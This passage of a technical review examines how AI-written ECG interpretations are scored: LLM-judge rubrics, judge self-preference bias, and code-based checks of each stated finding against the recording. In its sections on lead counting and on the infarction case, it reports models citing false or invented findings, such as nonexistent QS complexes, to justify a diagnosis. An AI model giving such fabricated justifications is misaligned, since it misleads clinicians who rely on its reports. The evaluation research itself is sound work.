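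Feature grounding scores specific terms higher than generic ones, which differs from the sense of "grounding" used so far. "The QRS duration is 172 ms" is as specific as "the QRS duration is 148 ms", and no level of the scale depends on whether the features are true.

The remaining two scores don't measure faithfulness either, so none of the eight does. Evidence-based reasoning is close to deduction. Clinical fidelity, despite its name, is a kind of plausibility, because it measures whether the text resembles what a clinician would write.

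### Readings A and B under the rubric

For the invented ECG with left bundle branch block, reading A has no errors, while reading B overstates the QRS duration and puts the notches in the wrong leads. Suppose the reference is a short report that consists of "Complete left bundle branch block. Abnormal ECG."

The table shows the points a careful scorer might award. For completeness, the scorer counts the five features that the prompt gives as examples (rhythm, PR interval, QRS duration, ST segment and T wave). For relevance, the scorer counts the five findings in each reading. In the last column, the scorer also has the tracing and gives no relevance points for false findings.

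| Score | Reading A | Reading B, report only | Reading B, report and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Analysis completeness | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Analysis relevance | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Lead coverage | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Lead accuracy | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Feature grounding | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Evidence-based reasoning | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Clinical fidelity | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Another scorer might differ by a few points, but a judge that sees only the report has no reason to score the two readings differently, because nothing in the report contradicts reading B. Scoring against the tracing as well changes four of the eight scores. Feature grounding stays the same because reading B cites its false features as explicitly as reading A cites its true ones.

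A more detailed reference would help if its details were right. The judge's prompt labels the reference as a clinician's interpretation, but that is doubtful for MIMIC-IV-ECG. In *ECG-LLM*, Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) tested their own model on the same collection and describe the collection's reference diagnoses as coming from the ECG device. A high score on these cases may therefore mean close agreement with an older computer program. Lan and colleagues also list a second test set of 2,041 ECGs from PTB-XL, where the references should be better because a second cardiologist checked many of the reports.

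In one of the cases that cardiologists reviewed for GEM, the report was not specific enough to check the heart rates that two models gave. GEM gave 121 beats per minute, and GPT-4o, which had FeatureDB's measurements, gave 132 for the same ECG. The report mentions atrial fibrillation with a rapid ventricular response, which fits any rate above 100. Both numbers may be defensible for different parts of the recording, because the rate varies from beat to beat in atrial fibrillation. But a judge with only this report would also have to accept 150.

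### GEM's scores, and what GEM had learned to write

The main test used 2,381 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG that were not in GEM's training set. One version of GEM started from LLaVA, a general image-and-text model with no ECG training, and the other started from PULSE.

| Score | PULSE | GEM, from LLaVA | GEM, from PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy (%) | 75.94 | 86.34 | 86.21 |
| Analysis completeness | 2.37 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
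| Analysis relevance | 2.39 | 5.01 | 4.91 |
| Lead coverage | 5.84 | 51.60 | 51.60 |
| Lead accuracy | 2.00 | 33.27 | 33.07 |
| Feature grounding | 50.18 | 74.48 | 74.95 |
| Evidence-based reasoning | 52.40 | 75.09 | 74.70 |
| Clinical fidelity | 51.63 | 75.28 | 74.87 |

GEM's best score for feature grounding is 24.8 points higher than PULSE's. In the abstract of the final NeurIPS paper, Lan and colleagues report a 25.3% gain in grounding, so the final scores probably differ slightly from these.

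GEM scored higher than PULSE in every row, including by about ten points on diagnosis. The gains in the last three rows are harder to interpret. GEM was trained on 30,000 explanations written by GPT-4o, whose prompt listed a realistic diagnostic process, grounded ECG understanding and evidence-based reasoning as key objectives. The last three scores in the rubric cover the same objectives under nearly the same names, and GPT-4o was also the judge. PULSE had no such training, so GEM would be expected to score higher on these criteria whether or not it reads the waveforms better.

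The two versions of GEM also got almost identical scores, although only one started from PULSE, which already had extensive ECG training. Both were then trained on the same data, which suggests that this data affects the scores more than PULSE's earlier training does.

### Counting leads

The lead coverage scores are probably percentages. The rubric gives one point per lead, and the score is supposed to be the average number of leads analysed, but an ECG has only 12 leads and GEM scored 51.60. If the scores are percentages, PULSE covered an average of 0.7 leads per ECG and GEM covered 6.2. Wizwand's *ECG Grounding on HiTSR L3 (ID)*, a web page that collects results on a different test set, lists values for the same score from 7.1 to 84, which also make sense only as percentages. Lead accuracy has the same problem, since 12 leads at 2 points each give a maximum of 24, below the reported 33.27.

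The increase is large whatever the unit, and the training data accounts for much of it. GPT-4o wrote the explanations under instructions that went through the leads and required careful analysis of each one. PULSE was trained mainly on short expansions of reports, which often name no lead.

A list of leads can look thorough without being evidence. In its reading of the ECG whose report consists only of "Atrial fibrillation", GEM cited the missing P waves and irregular intervals, then discussed the limb leads one by one, and finally the chest leads, V1 to V6, where it found no significant ST changes that would suggest a heart attack. It mentioned all 12 leads, while PULSE's reading of the same ECG mentioned none. But a cardiologist suspected ischaemia in the chest leads. A judge with only "Atrial fibrillation" as its reference would have no grounds to withhold the six points for those leads.

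Wizwand's leaderboard results, dated April 2026, suggest that this happens in more than one case. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, scores 69.3 on lead coverage, against 7.1 for PULSE, but only 60.9 on diagnosis accuracy, against 81.1 for PULSE. This kind of leaderboard is weaker evidence than the papers behind it, but the pattern is what one would expect from a model that can produce text that resembles a thorough ECG reading but is worse at making the diagnosis.

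Jin and colleagues replaced GEM's two lead scores with one called lead evidence validity. They define it as a measure of whether the statements about leads are correct and necessary for the diagnosis, and they explicitly reject maximising the number of leads mentioned. The judge gives 2 points for each key lead, or group of neighbouring leads, that the reading cites with explicit, matching evidence, 1 point if the evidence is partly correct, and 0 if the reading omits the lead or describes it wrongly.

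With this better rule, a model that describes four neighbouring leads separately should no longer get four times the credit for one observation. In left bundle branch block, the key evidence comes from V1 and V2 and from the lateral leads. Reading A would get 2 points for each of those groups, for a total of 4, and adding a sentence on how normal lead II looks would not raise its score.

Two weaknesses remain. A model that makes many statements about leads can gain points from the few that happen to match, because unsupported ones get 0 points instead of a deduction. The judge still cannot compare the evidence with the tracing, so with the short report as the reference, reading B would also get 4 points even though it places the notches in the wrong leads.

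### ECG-R1's results

Jin and colleagues used the new rubric to compare ECG-R1 with PULSE, GEM and 13 general or medical models on the same 2,381 ECGs, with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus as the judge. The table shows a selection of the results. The rows for completeness, relevance and lead evidence give average points per reading, and the other rows use a scale of 0 to 100.

| Score | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 Instant | Qwen3-VL-8B | MedGemma-27B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | PULSE | GEM | ECG-R1 |
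|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | 13.40 | 31.48 | 20.03 | 25.23 | 29.27 | 66.13 | 74.70 | 80.29 |
| Completeness | 2.41 | 3.03 | 2.67 | 3.20 | 1.83 | 1.90 | 4.25 | 6.51 |
| Relevance | 0.97 | 1.48 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.86 | 3.79 | 4.74 |
| Lead evidence validity | 0.74 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 4.41 | 5.81 |
| Feature grounding | 30.13 | 47.29 | 34.20 | 42.04 | 33.21 | 41.60 | 65.34 | 80.57 |
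| Reasoning | 21.47 | 40.33 | 28.35 | 36.14 | 29.41 | 39.42 | 63.15 | 79.08 |
| Clinical fidelity | 27.48 | 43.46 | 31.17 | 39.22 | 29.85 | 40.53 | 62.90 | 84.20 |

The gap in diagnosis accuracy between the ECG-specific models and the rest is too large to be an artefact of scoring. GPT-5.1 Instant, the best of the other 13, scored less than half as high as PULSE. Tests that compare only labels, with no judge of the reasoning, also show a gap for older models. On one such test, the CSN data set, GPT-4o was right in 57.5% of cases, GEM in 86.2% and ECG-R1 in 90.4%. GPT-5.1 Instant and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the general models that have replaced them.

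Jin and colleagues conclude that general and medical models hallucinate severely when they read ECGs. They note that these models score relatively well on completeness but badly on relevance and lead evidence, so their readings look like full analyses but have the wrong content. The conclusion is probably right, given how often the diagnoses are wrong. But the judge can recognise an invented diagnosis only because it conflicts with the report. An invented PR interval would usually pass, so the scores could just as well understate the problem.

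A reading can score low on feature grounding either because it cites false findings or because it cites hardly any. PULSE's diagnosis accuracy was twice that of GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 scored higher on feature grounding (47.29 against 41.60), completeness, lead evidence, reasoning and clinical fidelity. PULSE writes short readings that restate the diagnosis and cite few measurements, while GPT-5.1 writes long ones that cite many. PULSE's low score therefore doesn't mean that it cites false findings. Its 0.19 for lead evidence validity mostly reflects how rarely it mentions leads.

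### What happens when the judge changes

GEM's diagnosis accuracy was about 86% with GPT-4o as the judge and 74.70% with DeepSeek, on the same set of ECGs. Its feature grounding score fell from about 75 to 65. PULSE's scores fell by similar amounts, from 75.94 to 66.13 for diagnosis and from 50.18 to 41.60 for feature grounding. The change of judge may not be the only cause, since Jin and colleagues may have generated the readings with different settings. But GEM's lead over PULSE changed little. For diagnosis it was about 10 points under GPT-4o and 8.6 under DeepSeek, and for feature grounding it was about 24 points under both. The rubric thus seems much more dependable for ranking two very different models than for measuring how good either one is.

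Jin and colleagues argue in an appendix that GPT-4o was too lenient, and print three cases with both judges' comments. In the first, the reading was that the ECG was normal, but the reference contained signs of ischaemia or infarction. GPT-4o's comment mentioned the omission but emphasised that the rhythm was right, while DeepSeek's described the conclusion as incorrect.

In the other two cases, the arithmetic magnifies such differences. In one, DeepSeek split the reading into six diagnoses and gave points for four of them (67%): a slow sinus rhythm, a borderline delay between atria and ventricles, an old or recent inferior infarct, and lateral ischaemia (1 point). It gave 0 for anterior ischaemia and for disease of the left main coronary artery, which were not in the reference. GPT-4o's comment on the same reading did not mention these two additions.

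The last case is more extreme. GPT-4o grouped the reading's claims into two items and gave them 2 points and 1 point. Since any score above 0 counts as correct, the reading scored 100%. DeepSeek listed four items. It gave 2 points for the rhythm and conduction findings, which it treated as one item, and 0 each for an inferior infarct, lateral ischaemia and left main disease, so the reading scored 25%.

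| How to turn the points into a percentage | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items with more than 0 points | 2 of 2 = 100% | 1 of 4 = 25% |
| Share of all possible points | 3 of 4 = 75% | 2 of 8 = 25% |

The second row is a simple alternative that keeps the difference between full and partial credit. It narrows but does not close the gap between the judges, because they still count different things. The rubric awards points "per diagnosis" without specifying whether that means the diagnoses in the reference or those in the reading. If a judge counts the diagnoses in the reading, as DeepSeek did here, a model loses marks for every wrong addition but may lose none for an omission. If the judge counts those in the reference, every omission loses marks but wrong additions may not.

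DeepSeek's scores look more sensible in these three cases, because a reading with three unsupported diagnoses of serious heart disease should not get 100%. But Jin and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate their point, and they report no cardiologist's verdict on which judge was right. "Unsupported" also means only that the reference did not mention the diagnosis. If the patient did have anterior ischaemia and the ECG machine had missed it, the model would have lost marks for a correct diagnosis. This is a particular problem for ECG-R1, because one aim of its training protocol was to point out abnormalities that the report had missed.

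The scores may also be biased because each judge helped train the model it scored. GPT-4o wrote GEM's training explanations and then scored GEM. DeepSeek wrote ECG-R1's training explanations, picked the key phrases used in ECG-R1's reward, and then scored ECG-R1. A language model may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Lan and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 conference slides that a language-model judge can be biased, and proposed having several independent models score the same outputs.

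Jin and colleagues had GLM-5, an openly available model from another developer, score all the readings again. ECG-R1 still outperformed GEM on most measures, they report, but the size of its lead is more informative than the ranking.

| Score | ECG-R1's lead over GEM, DeepSeek as judge | ECG-R1's lead over GEM, GLM-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | 5.59 | 4.30 |
| Completeness | 2.26 | 0.13 |
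| Relevance | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Lead evidence validity | 1.40 | −0.21 |
| Feature grounding | 15.23 | 12.73 |
| Reasoning | 15.93 | 11.85 |
| Clinical fidelity | 21.30 | 17.65 |

ECG-R1's advantage shrank on all seven scores when GLM-5 was the judge. It almost vanished for completeness, and GEM scored higher on lead evidence validity, with 4.87 points to 4.66. This is consistent with DeepSeek favouring readings in its own style, although GLM-5 may simply divide a reading into items differently. Either way, the claim that ECG-R1 cites better evidence from the leads rests only on the scores from DeepSeek, which wrote the text ECG-R1 had learned to imitate.

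The ranking of the weaker models also changed with the judge. With DeepSeek as the judge, GPT-5.1 had the best diagnosis accuracy of the 13 general and medical models. With GLM-5 it scored almost the same (31.75%), but three medical models overtook it, and the smaller MedGemma-4B led with 35.66%. MiMo-VL-7B, a small general model, rose from 25.22 to 44.51 in clinical fidelity on the same readings. The ECG-specific models kept their large lead in diagnosis accuracy under both judges.

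Using more judges would help remove the preferences of any one judge, but it would not help with reading B. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and GLM-5 are all given the same two texts, so all three could agree on a QRS duration of 172 ms as easily as one could accept it.

### Why researchers use rubrics anyway

There is a strong practical case for rubrics, because a language model can use them to score far more readings than cardiologists have time to rate. The full comparison by Jin and colleagues covers 17 sets of readings, including two from different stages of ECG-R1's training, with 2,381 ECGs in each set. That makes 40,477 readings, and GLM-5 scored them all a second time. A cardiologist who spent five minutes on each would need about 3,400 hours to score them all once. For the same paper, cardiologists rated ECG-R1's readings of 100 ECGs.

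An openly available judge also makes the scoring repeatable. Jin and colleagues moved away from GPT-4o partly because its owner could restrict or withdraw it, and then nobody could reproduce the scores. Anyone can run DeepSeek or GLM-5 with the same prompt on a new model's readings and should get scores roughly comparable with the published ones.

Rubrics can also assess a whole text, however it is worded. Unlike the phrase-matching reward in ECG-R1's training, a language-model judge can match "the QRS complex lasts 148 ms" with "QRS duration is prolonged". It can also detect when a conclusion conflicts with the findings before it. Reading C, whose findings describe left bundle branch block but whose diagnosis is right bundle branch block, would lose points for both diagnosis and reasoning. Code that checks one measurement at a time would miss that error, because each of reading C's findings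 is true.

### A shorter rubric with fewer claims

Selivanov and colleagues took a simpler approach in July 2026. Their model, ECG-LLM, works from the signal and answers questions about it. For one of their tests they asked it for a concise written diagnosis, and a judge compared the answer with the reference. The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, which they ran on their own computers. It gave three scores, each 0 (poor), 1 (partial) or 2 (good):

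- correctness, for whether the main interpretation is accurate
- completeness, for whether the answer includes the important findings in the reference
- specificity, for whether the reference supports the answer's findings or is at least compatible with them

They chose a judge over automatic measures of word overlap because doctors can describe the same finding in different words, and because some errors matter more than others. They prompt the judge to accept equivalent wording and to penalise major errors, such as a missed infarct or an unsupported diagnosis. Under GEM's rubric, by contrast, a reading can lose as many points for missing a minor abnormality as for missing an infarct.

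The test used 1,000 ECGs each from MIMIC-IV-ECG, PTB-XL and UK Biobank, a large British health study. Selivanov and colleagues left out ECGs with entirely normal reports, so a model could not do well by calling everything normal. They compared ECG-LLM with PULSE, MedGemma-4B and ECG-Chat, another ECG-specific model that works from the signal.

ECG-LLM and PULSE did best. ECG-LLM had a clear advantage on UK Biobank, which was not among PULSE's reported training sources. On MIMIC-IV-ECG the two were about equal, with PULSE slightly ahead on completeness. On PTB-XL, ECG-LLM got top marks for correctness and specificity more often than PULSE, but both models often got only partial marks for completeness. ECG-Chat ran without the retrieval system that normally supports it, so its weaker results apply only to the core model.

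PULSE does much better here than in ECG-R1's table, where it scored far below GEM on everything except the diagnosis. The main reason is probably that Selivanov and colleagues asked for a short diagnosis and scored it as one, so PULSE lost no points for leaving out measurements and lists of leads.

The three-level scale is coarser than GEM's, but it makes the method's limits more obvious, because its scores measure agreement with a reference and are named as little more than that. The references for MIMIC-IV-ECG and UK Biobank came from the ECG machine, so for two of the three collections the test measures how well a model reproduces a machine's diagnosis. Selivanov and colleagues go further, concluding that good summaries confirm that ECG-LLM "grounds signal patterns" in clinical concepts. That is reasonable for the diagnoses, since the model had to get them from the signal, but it does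 not extend to the findings that a longer answer might cite. Reading B's misplaced notches are compatible with a report of left bundle branch block, so Reading B could get the full 2 points for specificity under this rubric too.

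## Checking each stated finding against the recording

Checking whether reading B's QRS duration of 172 ms is right requires measuring the ECG, so a judge that has only text cannot do it. ECG_ReasonEval, which Xu and colleagues published in March 2026, uses a language model to write a program for each explanation that takes such measurements. The program tests grounding, which Xu and colleagues call perception. A separate procedure tests deduction by comparing the findings with published clinical criteria.

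### Turning an explanation into code

The checker is an agent, a language model that writes code, runs it and fixes it if it fails. Xu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. For each ECG, the agent receives the explanation, ten seconds of signal from all 12 leads, and a set of measurements for each lead. It then works in three steps.

1. It splits the explanation into findings that code can test, and copies out the words behind each one. It skips vague remarks, named diagnoses and anything about pacemakers.
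2. It writes a function in the programming language Python that returns "true" or "false" for each finding.
3. It runs the function. If the code crashes, the agent gets the error message and tries again. If it never produces working code, the explanation counts as unverified, though this did not happen with the complete system.

The measurements come from a segmentation tool, a neural network that marks the start and end of every P wave, QRS complex and T wave. To check a finding such as "heart rate above 100", the code simply compares the measured rate with 100.

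The tool's output does not describe the shape of a wave, however. To test for a notched R wave, the agent has to write its own code to analyze the raw voltages, perhaps by counting the peaks within the QRS complex. It also has to decide how low an S wave must go to count as deep. Because it writes new code for every explanation, its definitions of "notched" and "deep" can change from one explanation to the next.

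Xu and colleagues report two main scores for perception:

share of findings verified = findings that pass ÷ all findings tested

full pass rate = explanations in which every finding passes ÷ all explanations

They also count the explanations in which at least half of the findings pass. With well-written code, reading B would do as follows.

| Finding in reading B | What the code could test | Result |
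|---|---|---|
| The QRS duration is 172 ms | Time from the start to the end of the QRS complex | False |
| V1 and V2 have deep S waves | Lowest voltage after the R wave in V1 and V2 | True |
| I, aVL, V5 and V6 have broad, slurred R waves | Width and slope of the R wave in each lead | True |
| The same leads have no q waves | Whether the QRS complex starts with an upward stroke | True |
| I and aVL have notches | Number of peaks in the R wave | False |

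Reading B's share verified is therefore 60%, and it does not pass in full. Readings A and C would.

The result depends on how strict the code is. The true duration of 148 ms is a global measurement, while the tool gives an average for each lead, which is usually shorter. If lead II gives 140 ms and the code allows a difference of 5 ms, reading A fails too. If the code only checks whether the QRS complex lasts more than 120 ms, reading B's 172 ms passes. Xu and colleagues' printed instructions are to translate the text literally into code, but they set no tolerance for numbers.

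### Matching the findings to clinical criteria

For deduction, Xu and colleagues first built a database of diagnostic criteria from articles on the ECG library LITFL, ECGPedia, WikiEM (an emergency medicine site) and Wikipedia. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro each extracted the criteria from every article, both as exact quotations and as a structured summary.

To score an explanation, the program deletes the model's diagnosis and turns the remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then retrieves the *k* database entries with the most similar embeddings and calculates

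Precision@k = retrieved entries that belong to the true diagnosis ÷ k

Without its last sentence, reading B still describes a wide QRS complex, deep S waves in V1 and V2, and notched R waves in lateral leads. If four of the five closest entries were for complete left bundle branch block and one was for the incomplete form, Precision@5 would be 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The false duration and misplaced notches should hardly lower the score, which is appropriate for a test of deduction.

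One flaw is that readings A and C get the same score, although reading C concludes that the patient has right bundle branch block. The two readings contain the same findings once the program has deleted the diagnoses, and the program compares the retrieved criteria with the patient's true diagnosis, not with the model's diagnosis. Reading C would therefore score well on both perception and deduction, and poorly only on diagnostic accuracy.

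The method can also penalise a valid deduction. Suppose a model misreads the same ECG, describes the typical signs of right bundle branch block and diagnoses it. The conclusion follows from the findings, but Precision@k would be close to zero. The score measures whether the stated findings point to the right diagnosis, so a high score requires findings that are true, or at least typical of that diagnosis, as well as medical knowledge.

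Text similarity also does a poor job of separating criteria that differ by one word. In one printed example, a physician defined incomplete right bundle branch block as a QRS duration of 0.10 to 0.11 seconds with a shape like right bundle branch block that does not meet the criteria for the complete form. The two closest entries, with similarities of 0.8904 and 0.8902, were for incomplete *left* bundle branch block. The next three were correct, starting at 0.8898. Precision@5 was therefore 0.6, but Precision@1 was 0 because the first correct entry scored 0.0006 below the top one.

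### How often the checker is right

To validate the perception test, Xu and colleagues ran it on 1,000 notes written by cardiologists, each paired with its ECG, from MIMIC-IV-ECG. They tuned the system on 10% of the notes and tested it on the rest. If the cardiologists described the ECGs correctly, a perfect checker would pass every note.

They then reversed descriptors in the notes, so that "wide" became "narrow" and "ST elevation" became "ST depression". The checker should reject these altered notes. A checker that rejected everything would score perfectly on them, so the results on the original notes matter too.

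| Version of the checker | Findings verified in real notes | Real notes that pass in full | Reversed notes that pass in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 83.0% | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Without the neural network for segmentation | 75.4% | 58.1% | 12.8% |
| Without any tools | 68.8% | 46.3% | 14.1% |
| With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model | 50.6% | 24.4% | 2.7% |

The complete system clearly distinguishes real notes from reversed ones. But the 12.4% pass rate for reversed notes applies to whole notes, and a single false finding may pass more often. The results for real notes fit an average of about two findings per note, since 0.83 × 0.83 is 0.69. If both findings were reversed, each would have to pass about 35% of the time to produce 12.4%. If only one was reversed and the true one passed 83% of the time, the false one would pass about 15% of the time.

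The reversed notes are also an easier test than reading B. They replace findings with their opposites, such as a regular rhythm instead of an irregular one. Reading B's two errors are a wrong number and a finding moved to another lead, and the published list of reversals includes neither kind. How often the checker would catch such errors is unknown.

Physicians then reviewed the real notes that had failed during tuning. They attributed 63% of the failures to small segmentation errors, such as measuring a QRS duration as 121 ms when the limit was 120 ms. In 17%, they all agreed that the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong. The rest included notes such as "within normal limits", which the code could not check without the patient's age or other details. The tuning set had only about 100 notes, so if a third of them failed, the 17% amounts to five or six notes.

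Xu and colleagues print four of the notes that the physicians judged to be wrong. One reports a short PR interval, but the reviewers thought the interval looked normal. Another reports ST changes in the limb leads, but a reviewer attributed them to artefact and said there was no incomplete right bundle branch block either. A rubric judge that used these notes as its reference would reward a model for repeating the mistakes.

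Not all four are clear errors. One is the claim that the ECG meets the voltage criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy. The physicians disagreed, partly because they saw no left axis deviation or strain pattern (ST and T-wave changes that often accompany hypertrophy). But a patient can meet the voltage criteria without either, so their absence doesn't disprove the claim. The physicians also reviewed only the notes that failed, so they may have missed errors in notes that passed.

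For deduction, three physicians (an internal medicine resident, a cardiology fellow and a division chief of cardiology) wrote their own criteria for each diagnosis. The closest database entry had the right diagnosis for about 80% of their definitions, and Precision@5 was between 0.75 and 0.78. It would be harder for a model to reach the same score, because a description of one patient's ECG is usually less complete than a general definition of a disease.

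### What the models' explanations scored

Xu and colleagues tested two models built for signals and two general models on four tasks. OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med (a clinical model that also takes medical images) received the ECG signal. Claude Opus 4.5 received the ECG as either an array of numbers or a plotted image, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received only the plot. In one task, the models chose among eight diagnoses for ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG. The other three tasks used multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, rhythm and wave shape from the ECG-QA dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the four tasks.

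| Model and input | Findings verified | Explanations that pass in full | Precision@5 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM, signal | 52–62% | 7–30% | 0.07–0.21 | 1–15% |
| QoQ-Med, signal | 46–69% | 0–25% | 0.08–0.19 | 8–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, numbers | 53–66% | 2–9% | 0.09–0.22 | 14–18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plot | 52–59% | 3–6% | 0.20–0.25 | 20–22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plot | 63–67% | 15–16% | 0.27–0.48 | 28–39% |

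Gemini had the best deduction and accuracy on every task. Its full pass rate was also the most consistent, although OpenTSLM had a higher rate on wave shape (30%) and QoQ-Med on rhythm (25%). All the models' rates were far below the 66.9% for cardiologists' notes.

The full pass rate exaggerates that gap, because an explanation with more findings has more chances to fail. If each of Gemini's findings has a 65% chance of passing, independently of the others, an explanation with two findings passes 42% of the time and one with four passes 18%. Gemini's actual rate of 15–16% is therefore close to what we would expect from about four findings per explanation, twice as many as in the cardiologists' notes. If cardiologists had also written four findings per note, with 83% of them verified, about 47% of their notes would have passed, still three times Gemini's rate. These figures are rough, because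 findings in one explanation are unlikely to be fully independent.

The share of findings verified is fairer to long explanations than the full pass rate. Claude with the plot is about ten points behind Gemini on this measure, but three or four times worse on the full pass rate. The share verified differs from the share of findings that are true because the checker rejects some true findings and accepts some false ones. If it passes 83% of true findings and between 15% and 35% of false ones, as the validation suggests, then roughly 60–75% of Gemini's findings were true, and about 45–60% of those from Claude with the plot.

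A large minority of the findings these models cited were therefore probably false. The checker used Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the models tested, so it could have favoured that model's explanations, but the model's low scores give little sign of this.

### Does accuracy depend on seeing the signal?

Xu and colleagues found that final accuracy correlated strongly with deduction (r = 0.70) but only weakly with perception (r = 0.18). A correlation of 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. They conclude that a model can classify ECGs well without reading the signal correctly, and suggest that the better models may have memorised which descriptions go with which diagnoses.

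The correlations cannot show that perception hardly matters, because they change too much when one model is added. Each data point is one model's average on one task. The reported correlations, 0.18 with the share of findings verified and 0.70 with Precision@5, can be reproduced from the published results only by leaving out Gemini's four data points. Including them raises the correlations to about 0.50 and 0.88.

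Deduction is also linked with final accuracy partly because the program scores both Precision@k and final accuracy against the patient's true diagnosis. An explanation of the wrong disease therefore usually scores low on both. The perception score isn't measured against the diagnosis.

Accuracy was also too low to show what a model can do without reading the signal. Xu and colleagues describe Claude with the plot as highly accurate overall, but it was right in only 20–22% of cases. Guessing among eight equally common diagnoses would give 12.5%. Even Gemini never exceeded 39%, so most of the explanations accompanied wrong answers. Xu and colleagues do not report separate scores for the explanations that accompanied correct answers, so their results do not show how often a correct diagnosis comes with false findings.

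ECG reading remained difficult for general models in later tests. It was the task on which language models scored lowest in *CardioBench*, a July 2026 test of cardiovascular care. The best model scored 20.15 on ECGs, while scores for other cardiovascular images ranged from 35.19 to 51.68.

A comparison within one model gives better evidence that accuracy and grounding do not always go together. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same tasks twice, once with numbers and once with a plot.

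| Task | Accuracy with numbers | Accuracy with plot | Findings verified with numbers | Findings verified with plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ECG diagnoses | 16% | 22% | 66% | 56% |
| ECG-QA diagnosis | 18% | 22% | 55% | 59% |
| ECG-QA rhythm | 15% | 20% | 61% | 57% |
| ECG-QA wave shape | 14% | 21% | 53% | 52% |

The plot improved Claude's accuracy on all four tasks, but the share of its findings that were verified fell on three. The image helped Claude choose the right label without making its description of the ECG more reliable. The accuracy gains are only four to seven points, and the two formats may have led Claude to cite different kinds of findings. Still, this comparison holds the model's medical knowledge constant, unlike the correlations across models.

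### The infarction and the missing QS complexes

In one case, Claude correctly diagnosed a myocardial infarction from a plot but gave false reasons. It cited "deep QS complexes" and deep Q waves. A QS complex is a QRS complex that goes only downwards, with no R wave, and it can appear in leads that face dead heart muscle. QS complexes would have been good evidence of an infarction, but this patient's ECG had none.

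Xu and colleagues infer that Claude predicted the label first and then invented the justification, because its text states the diagnosis before the findings. They also cite Claude's overall results, which were better than the signal models' on deduction but poor on perception. OpenTSLM tended to fail in the opposite way. In their example, it correctly described inverted T waves but did not connect them and the high QRS voltage to left ventricular hypertrophy.

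Claude's explanation was badly grounded, but it may still have been faithful. Claude could have mistaken a tiny R wave and a deep S wave for a QS complex, and diagnosed an infarction because of that mistake. The order of the sentences doesn't show whether this happened, since a model can use a finding that it mentions only later.

Comparing the text with the signal cannot show which of these accounts is right, because both predict the same false sentence. Distinguishing them requires tests that remove or swap the recording. The comparison also cannot show whether a model read a correct finding from the recording or guessed it from the diagnosis, because the code verifies the finding either way.

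### Fixed rules in place of new code

A later paper, *RAG-TRACE* (Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini, 2026), uses tests written in advance, so a language model doesn't have to decide each time what counts as a long PR interval. It studies reports by a language model that could look up diagnostic criteria, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The criteria came from a library of 47 short cards, 14 of which had a numerical test, such as a QRS duration of at least 120 ms. The other 33 concerned matters that the ECG measurements could not confirm, such as potassium levels or the thickness of the heart wall.

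A separate classifier estimated the probability of each of five broad diagnostic classes for 1,083 patients from PTB-XL. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, then wrote the reports, with instructions to include only diagnoses with a probability of at least 50%. A fixed program compared each criterion cited in the reports with measurements from Marquette 12SL, a commercial ECG analysis program. A criterion counted as unsupported if the measurements contradicted it or if it had no numerical test.

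With the same instructions and output format, the share of reports with an unsupported criterion rose from 17.4% without the cards to 31.1% with them. In both conditions, the model named hypertrophy for 67 of the 107 patients who had it (62.6%), so a test of hypertrophy recall alone would have missed the increase in unsupported criteria.

In the main experiment, the program removed 647 criteria from GPT-4.1-mini's reports as unsupported, mostly because they could not be tested. The measurements contradicted only eight of them. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the measurements contradicted 211 of roughly 540 testable criteria, or 39%, compared with about 2% for GPT-4.1-mini. Irankhah and colleagues note that they built the library to expose such failures, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary clinical use.

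A second measurement program, Uni-G, checked the first and also found 203 of Qwen3-8B's 211 contradicted criteria to be false. ECG_ReasonEval has no such check, even though small segmentation errors caused most of its failures on real notes.

Even a criterion that both programs confirm may not matter to a cardiologist. Irankhah and colleagues kept only the criteria on which both programs agreed and compared them with the statements that cardiologists had recorded for the same ECGs. They found a corresponding statement for only 27.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's criteria and 12.8% of Qwen3-8B's. The cardiologists may have judged many of the other findings too minor to record.

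The fixed rules can also clean up a report before a doctor reads it. Irankhah and colleagues delete the unsupported criteria and leave the diagnosis unchanged. *ATRIA* (June 2026), a reporting system, has a review agent that looks for omitted, unsupported or contradictory statements and sends the draft back for revision. Both approaches should improve grounding. But deleting a false reason without reconsidering the diagnosis does not improve faithfulness, and it can make a report harder to judge. If the rules had deleted the claim of QS complexes from Claude's infarction report, the doctor would have seen the same diagnosis and no sign that the model had misdescribed the tracing.

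Wang, Chang and colleagues argue in *Position* that a system should instead first extract measurable evidence from particular parts of the signal and then interpret it. If the diagnosis really depended on those measurements, a false measurement would count against the diagnosis as well as the explanation.

### Measurements by newer models

In August 2026, Gao, Xu and colleagues (*Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*) compared the heart rates and intervals in newer general models' reports with values derived from the waveforms of 79,981 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG. GPT-5.4's heart rates were off by an average of 6.45 beats per minute and Claude Opus 4.7's by 8.37. The best general models had average errors of 14 to 21 ms for the QRS duration and 24 to 26 ms for the PR interval.

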